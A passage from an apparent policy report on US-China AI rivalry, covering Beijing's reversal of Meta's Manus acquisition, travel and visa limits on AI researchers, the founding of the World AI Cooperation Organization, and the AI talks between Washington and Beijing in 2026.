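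On this reading, the connection to China comes from work done there rather than the founders' nationality. A Chinese engineer who started a company from scratch in Singapore would probably be outside the rules, but one who first built a prototype in Beijing might still be covered, even years later. Manus has already replaced the framework that runs its agents, and enough rewriting would leave little of the original software. Neither the measures nor the order sets a point at which such a project stops being Chinese.

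American export law, by contrast, has a "deemed export" rule, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as exporting it to that person's country. The rule depends on the person's citizenship or permanent residence, and permanent residents of the United States are exempt. It applies only to technology on a control list, so a company can check in advance whether it needs a licence.

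### The power Beijing used

The commerce ministry's January statement mentioned laws on technology exports, data transfers and overseas investment. None of these laws would have let officials reverse a change of ownership, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). Competition law might have, but regulators would have needed to show evidence of harm to competition and publish their reasons. A security review requires no published reasons, and companies can't appeal the decision or challenge it in court.

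The order is one sentence long and does not name Meta, identify the danger to national security, or list the technology, data and people that belonged to the "project". The Next Web reported that the NDRC had found violations of technology export rules, but the order contains no such finding. Such a finding would not have been obvious, because China's list of restricted exports covers AI interfaces only if they are designed specifically for Chinese or the languages of China's minorities.

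Lawyers and journalists have therefore had to infer Beijing's motives. Zhou thinks officials feared losing technology, data and skilled people to an American competitor. Gordon doubts that Manus was particularly strategic and suspects that Beijing wanted to discourage other companies from what critics call "Singapore-washing".

Forcing Meta and Manus to separate makes more sense as a deterrent than as a way to protect secrets. Even after the shares are returned, Meta's engineers will still know what they learned in the months they worked with the Manus team, as Tom's Hardware's *Meta cuts Manus off from its internal systems* pointed out. Meta has since released its own agent, Muse, though there is no public evidence that it uses Manus's methods. The separation still warns other founders that a sale to an American buyer may be undone.

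The warning could also backfire. Gordon expects some founders to set up abroad from the start, before they have any work in China for Beijing to claim. China would then lose these companies' early years as well as their later ones.

### Approval for foreign travel

A month after the order, Bloomberg reported that Chinese agencies had begun requiring some AI professionals at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. The report, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (Bloomberg Law, 2026), relied on anonymous sources. China had long held the passports of some academics and employees of state-owned companies, but restricting travel by staff at private AI companies was new.

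According to *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026), the requirement reportedly covers founders, researchers and executives, but it is unclear whether officials choose people by seniority or by role. It is also not known how many people have applied or how often officials refuse. If officials approve nearly every trip, the rule mainly helps the government keep track of people. If they often refuse, Chinese researchers will miss conferences and find it harder to take jobs abroad.

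Even a lenient rule could discourage researchers from returning to China. Someone with a secure job in California might accept lower pay in Beijing if they could change their mind later, but not if they might need official permission to leave again. Damien Ma, who directs Carnegie China, told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that for keeping talent, "carrots are more important than sticks".

### American limits on entry and research

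US measures mostly affect people entering the country. On May 28, 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with links to the Communist Party or studying in critical fields. Two weeks later, President Trump announced a deal in which China would supply rare earths and magnets, and Chinese students could continue to attend American universities. The announcement is unusually direct evidence of bargaining across issues, because Trump himself named both sides of the exchange.

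The policy had changed, but students had seen how quickly it could change again. The Institute of International Education found that 17% fewer new international students enrolled at American institutions that autumn. The figure covers all countries and subjects, so it doesn't measure how many Chinese AI researchers stayed away because of Rubio's statement. A 2020 ban still kept out many graduate students and researchers with ties to Chinese institutions that Washington links to the military.

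In September 2025, Trump also imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States. The H-1B is the main work visa for skilled foreigners. The requirement was to last 12 months unless the president extended it. Immigration officials later said it did not apply to people who changed their status inside the country, such as many foreign graduates of American universities. A leading AI company can easily afford the payment, but it could exceed what a university pays a postdoctoral researcher in a year.

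Prosecutions affected people who had already settled in the United States. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage. It charged several academics with hiding Chinese posts or funding rather than with stealing secrets, and some of these cases collapsed. In January 2022, for example, prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By contrast, in January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI chips and data centres to benefit China.

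In *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues studied how the China Initiative affected scientists. They used the affiliations on published papers to find scientists of Chinese origin who had left the United States. Departures rose by 75% after the programme began, and two-thirds of those who left went to China, according to a Stanford summary of the study. In a survey of about 1,300 Chinese-origin professors at American universities, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving.

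The survey makes it plausible that the prosecutions caused some of these departures. But departures were already rising before 2018, China was spending more on research, and the pandemic began in 2020, so the programme can't explain the whole 75%. The study also covered all of science, not just AI.

Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (2023) that the China Initiative also lowered the average quality of publications by Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans. Ruixue Jia and colleagues (2024) found that American life scientists with collaborators in China became less productive after US health officials began investigating such ties.

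Private organisations sometimes restrict collaboration because they fear breaking the law. In late March 2026, the NeurIPS conference barred submissions from Chinese companies under US sanctions, citing legal advice that accepting them could be illegal. Chinese organisations called for a boycott. Gordon reported that the conference quickly reversed the rule and blamed a miscommunication with its legal team. About two-fifths of NeurIPS authors work in China, so the conference could have lost a large share of its papers in a boycott.

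The reversal suggests the organisers had gone further than they needed to. Organisations that read sanctions cautiously can exclude researchers even when officials have not asked them to, and one with less to lose from a boycott might have kept the rule.

### How the two governments' measures compare

| Stage | Chinese measures | American measures |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving | Reported travel approvals, and limits on the Manus founders during the review | No general limit on researchers, but Americans need a licence to support advanced Chinese chip plants |
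| Arriving | Visas, grants and salaries to attract scientists | Student visa restrictions and the $100,000 H-1B payment |
| Working together | Review of foreign takeovers, and possible approval requirements for US investment | Deemed-export licences, sanctions, investment limits and prosecutions |

American companies lose potential employees because the Chinese government has made it harder to leave China and the US government has made it harder to enter the United States.

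American visa limits are easier to avoid than Chinese travel restrictions. A student who can't get an American visa may still go to Britain or Singapore, whereas Chinese officials can stop a researcher in Beijing from going abroad at all. But American visa policy affects far more people, because the reported Chinese travel approvals apply only to staff whom Beijing considers strategically important.

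### What travel limits protect when models are open

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, along with papers and software that explain much of how they work. An American competitor can study these without meeting anyone from the company, so keeping DeepSeek's researchers in China does nothing to protect what it has already published.

The researchers also know things the company hasn't published, such as how it selected its training data, which experiments failed and what it plans to try next. A competitor who learned that a promising method had failed could save months of work and a lot of compute. This knowledge loses value as methods improve, but delaying its spread by even a year could matter, because the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold in that time.

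Travel limits only partly protect such knowledge. A researcher can describe a failed experiment in a video call, and a discreet traveller gives away little on a short conference trip. The limits are better suited to preventing permanent moves, through which China would lose a researcher's future work as well as their existing knowledge.

Beijing's main aim may be to keep that future work in China. DeepSeek is one of the two companies that Bloomberg named, even though it releases its models openly and so gives officials less reason to worry about secrets than companies with closed models do. This is only weak evidence, because DeepSeek also has unpublished methods. Comparing how often officials refuse short trips and long stays would be more informative, because a researcher can reveal a secret on either but is much more likely to take a foreign job during a long stay.

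## The World AI Cooperation Organization and competing rules for AI

While Chinese agencies were restricting foreign travel by some of the country's AI researchers, the government was inviting other countries to join an organisation for sharing the technology. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). None belongs to the G7, the group of large, rich democracies that includes the United States. A year earlier, the White House had predicted that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards. If that is right, countries that use Chinese AI should be more likely to join Chinese-led institutions.

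### What the agreement requires of members

Beijing prepared for WAICO in stages. Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and China's annual AI conference in Shanghai produced a declaration on AI safety and development in 2024, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026). Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the 2025 conference.

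Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviewed the founding agreement article by article. WAICO has four purposes: to develop AI that serves people and is available to all, to create an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for AI, to narrow the gap between countries with the technology and those without it, and to address the risks of AI. It covers only civilian AI. Its functions include matching suppliers with buyers among the members, training people, encouraging open-source development, and coordinating national strategies, rules and technical standards.

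A Council of member states makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council needs a quorum of two-thirds of its members and tries to reach consensus. If it can't, two-thirds of those present and voting can pass a decision. With 38 members, the number reported by November, at least 26 would have to attend, and if only those 26 voted, 18 could pass a decision. China therefore has no formal veto, though 13 countries could block a decision if all 38 voted.

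Magliveras worries about the organisation's early months because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. A Council of three could meet with two members present. Magliveras thinks one vote could then carry a decision, but one vote out of two is less than the required two-thirds, so both members would have to agree unless one abstained. China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6, Xinhua reported. China was the first member to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), so WAICO still needed two more ratifications.

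Members' clearest obligation is to pay annual contributions. The Council will set these using the classes of the Universal Postal Union, which charges richer countries more, and may also consider what each member can afford. WAICO can accept money from companies, individuals and other governments if the Council approves and the money doesn't distort the organisation's aims. This would let China pay much more than its assessed share, which could give it influence beyond what the voting rules provide. A member can leave with a year's notice but still owes its contributions.

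Joining currently commits a government to very little. Members agree to coordinate their AI rules, but Magliveras describes no penalty for a country that ignores the other members. The Council may be able to adopt binding principles later.

### Who signed and who did not

This is the membership at the end of July, as listed in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards:

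| Region | Signed on July 16, 2026 | Signed on July 30 or 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
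| Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Dominica signed on July 30 and the other seven latecomers signed a day later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries have nearly half the world's population. The true figure is closer to 40%, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of those people.

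No major Western democracy signed, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, but Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa did. India, which belongs to BRICS with China, did not sign. Neither did Singapore or Thailand, although Thailand's prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference.

A country can join WAICO without choosing China over the United States. Malaysia joined a year after it began requiring permits for re-exports of American AI chips, and it still depends on those chips. Washington's November chip rule listed Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil as diversion risks, but probably not because of their WAICO membership, since it also listed Singapore and Thailand, which haven't joined.

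### What China offers developing countries

Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years, a figure also given in *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. According to Caixin Global (2026), China will also set up centres for applying AI with regional groups such as the African Union and ASEAN, and provide its Mazu weather-warning system to 30 countries.

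The training programme is small. Even if China reserved every place for WAICO's other 37 members, each would get about 27 a year, and the places are for developing countries in general. The programme could still matter if it trained officials who choose their government's software or write its AI rules.

Training addresses a shortage of digital skills. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), 27.5% of working-age people in richer countries, which Microsoft calls the Global North, used generative AI, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. Only 65.7% of people in the South had internet access, and 48.2% had digital skills. People without internet access or digital skills can do little with a free model.

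China has promised much less on computing power. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked at the launch for wider access to advanced models and compute, but none of the pledges Caixin lists includes a quantity of chips or computing time. Huawei can't make enough chips even for Chinese customers. American controls on chipmaking machines and memory have therefore probably limited what Beijing can offer, although it might have kept scarce chips at home anyway.

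Open models are China's most valuable offering. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that cheap, capable models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 support Beijing's bid to write rules for AI. But anyone can download Kimi, so while free models may earn China goodwill, they give other governments no direct reason to join WAICO.

That could change if Beijing restricted exports of its best models, as it proposed in October, and gave WAICO members easier access. Easier access would then be a benefit of membership, but China would find it harder to present its AI as a public good. According to Asia Society, the heads of Chinese laboratories said in July that they had felt no government pressure to close their models.

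### The American position and the United Nations

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains the most complete official American statement on international rules for AI. The White House accused international bodies of promoting burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, and said Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It wanted American diplomats to use their positions in these bodies to support innovation and American values, and to counter authoritarian influence. That September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

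Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by India's World, described Washington as "rapidly retreating from global cyber and AI norms-setting processes". That fairly describes its diplomacy, but Washington still sets rules through its exports. A Malaysian data centre that wants Nvidia's chips must already follow American licence conditions, while WAICO's Council cannot yet impose requirements on anyone. The American AI Exports Program also offers countries a package of products, but no vote.

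The United Nations is a third venue. On August 26, 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks, opportunities and effects. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy and receive the panel's annual report, Xinhua reported. Neither body deals with military AI. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), a draft from July, already included this limit. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, but the General Assembly approved them by a large majority.

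At the dialogue's first session, in Geneva in July 2026, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs. China presented its cheap open models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The next session will be in New York in 2027.

WAICO is outside the UN system, but its founding agreement commits it to working towards convergence with the UN's efforts. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, a warning that applies to China as well as the United States. The UN is planning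 its own fund for AI development, which could compete with WAICO's training and technology programmes or pay for some of them.

Neither UN body can make binding rules. Magliveras thinks this leaves room for WAICO, whose work could become a basis for any later UN agreement. But WAICO's 38 members are only a fifth of the UN's 193. China already works at the UN with the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, so WAICO does not bring it many new votes. WAICO could help China more by preparing detailed proposals, since a permanent secretariat in Shanghai can draft a technical standard before diplomats from other countries have seen one.

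### Rules are different from sales

*China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes a shift in Chinese AI diplomacy from infrastructure and its technical standards towards wider norms and institutions. Beijing offers the two together, which makes them easy to confuse. A government that buys a Chinese model can switch to an American one the next year, but if it has accepted a rule about testing models before hospitals use them, that rule still applies after the switch.

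On the main questions of principle, Beijing and Washington are closer than their speeches suggest:

- **Who decides.** Beijing wants governments to negotiate in bodies where developing countries have a large say. Washington prefers to leave decisions to individual countries and companies, though it expects buyers of its chips to follow its export rules.
- **Sovereignty.** China's 2023 initiative calls for respect for each country's sovereignty over AI. The American rejection of centralised control also protects a country's right to make its own rules. Neither government wants an outside inspector in its laboratories.
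- **Safety.** Both say they want safe AI. WAICO's stated aim is safe, ethical and trustworthy AI, without a definition of any of these. Washington worries more about regulation slowing its companies and about rivals gaining dangerous capabilities.
- **Open access.** Both governments have endorsed open models. Beijing's call for a "non-discriminatory" environment is partly an objection to American chip controls, but its own draft export controls would also restrict some advanced models.

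The largest practical disagreement is over chips, since Washington thinks it has the right to decide who gets them and Beijing calls this discrimination. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises commentary that presents a choice between WAICO and a US approach centred on export controls. That comparison leaves out American exports and Chinese controls.

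Sales can still shape rules if switching supplier is expensive. Cronin, in *How US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, warns that Chinese models, training, standards and infrastructure could together make developing countries dependent on China. The risk is low if a ministry can replace a Chinese model by downloading another. It is higher if the ministry's data centre also uses Huawei equipment, its staff know only Chinese software and its procurement rules refer to Chinese standards. American packages of chips, models and services could create the same kind of dependence.

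### Whether countries that use DeepSeek joined WAICO

Data from before the signing allow a rough test of whether countries' choice of AI rules follows their choice of AI technology. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated DeepSeek's market share in each country in late 2025, about seven months before the first countries signed. Microsoft published exact figures for the four countries with the highest shares and ranges for most others. The figures below for Iran, Syria and the four African countries come from press accounts of the same estimates.

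| Country | DeepSeek's share, late 2025 | Signed by July 31, 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| China | 89% | Yes |
| Belarus | 56% | Yes |
| Cuba | 49% | Yes |
| Russia | 43% | Yes |
| Iran | About 25% | Yes, two weeks after the launch |
| Syria | About 23% | No |
| Ethiopia | 11–14% | Yes |
| Niger, Uganda and Zimbabwe | 11–14% | No |
| Israel and South Korea | Minimal | No |

The top of the table fits the prediction well. Apart from China, 28 of the other 192 UN members signed on July 16. If signing had nothing to do with DeepSeek's popularity, the chance that Belarus, Cuba and Russia would all be among them would be:

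28/192 × 27/191 × 26/190 ≈ 0.0028

That is about 1 in 350, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But it doesn't show that using DeepSeek led these governments to join.

Further down the table, DeepSeek's share no longer matches which countries signed. Ethiopia signed but Niger, Uganda and Zimbabwe did not, although DeepSeek had a similar share in all four. Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek's usage in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions, yet only 13 of Africa's 54 countries had signed by the end of July. Serbia signed even though DeepSeek's adoption remained low in most of Europe.

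Political alignment could explain the top of the table by itself. Belarus, Cuba and Russia have poor relations with Washington and close ones with Beijing, and did long before DeepSeek existed. Their governments would probably have joined a Chinese-led organisation whichever chatbot their citizens used. Bad relations with Washington also led to sanctions, and American companies generally don't offer their chatbots in these countries. Microsoft lists restrictions on US services as a reason for DeepSeek's success there. The same political conflict could therefore have raised DeepSeek's share and led these governments to sign, without either causing the other.

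Comparing Iran and Syria helps separate the two explanations. DeepSeek had about the same share in each, and both had spent years under American sanctions. But Syria's new government has sought better relations with Washington since Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, while Iran's relations with Washington remain hostile. Iran signed and Syria did not, as one would expect if alignment mattered more than use. But this is only one pair of countries, and Syria's government has had more urgent priorities than AI diplomacy.

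The estimates are uncertain. To measure AI use, Microsoft collects anonymised data from its products and adjusts them for the devices and operating systems people use, internet access and population. In a simplified case, if 30% of the computers it observes in a country are used for AI and 60% of the people are online, it would estimate that 18% of the population uses AI. Microsoft describes this method for AI use in general, but DeepSeek's share probably comes from the same kind of data.

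Such data are probably least reliable where Microsoft sees few devices, as in Cuba, or where most people go online by phone, as in much of Africa. They would also miss a company that runs DeepSeek's open weights on its own servers. Microsoft sells competing AI services and owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it has an interest in how policymakers see DeepSeek's growth.

A model can also have a high market share but few users. If 10% of a country's people use AI and DeepSeek has 12% of the market, only about 1.2% of the population uses it. So few users are unlikely to put much pressure on a foreign ministry.

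A better test would measure every Chinese model's share in every country, and compare countries with similar politics and access to American services. It would also track what members do after joining. If members that rely heavily on Chinese models adopted WAICO's technical standards sooner than other members, that would be much stronger evidence than the fact that they signed.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

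The two governments also negotiate directly. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. By July 2026, they were preparing the first official AI talks between the two countries under Trump, TNW reported. After a summit between Trump and Xi in September, Washington announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

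The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, and Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) describe several outcomes, which differ in how firm they are:

| Outcome | Who described it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| An AI dialogue and a channel for incidents | Washington, in September | An announced arrangement |
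| Some "joint guardrails" are needed | Trump, after Shenzhen | A spoken remark without details |
| AI should stay "always under human control" | China's account of the Shenzhen meeting | A general principle |
| Humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | In no written statement released after the talks |

Bessent's claim would be the most important of these if both governments confirmed it, because it covers much more than nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike or only that someone can switch the system off. Without an agreed text, each government can interpret the promise as it likes, or deny having made it.

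The dialogue and the incident channel are more modest but easier to judge. The test is whether officials meet, and whether a government that discovers an AI agent attacking foreign computers warns the other side. Such a warning could help prevent one country from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen even though Washington had announced its limits on rented chips four days earlier. The dispute over chips may have restricted what they could settle.

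There is little evidence that the chip dispute prompted the talks either. Washington has restricted AI chips since 2022, so the restrictions can't explain why official talks took place in 2024, lapsed and resumed in 2026. The trade truce gave the leaders regular occasions to meet, and AI systems had become much better at hacking, which gave both sides a reason to want an incident channel. The dispute over distillation is more clearly connected to the talks, since American officials raised it with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July.

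If the two governments tried to agree on limits for the most powerful models, they would find it harder to keep chips out of the talks. To check compliance, each would need to know roughly how many advanced chips the other had and what the other's largest data centres were doing. China would have to reveal how well it had got around American controls, and Washington could use that information to tighten them.
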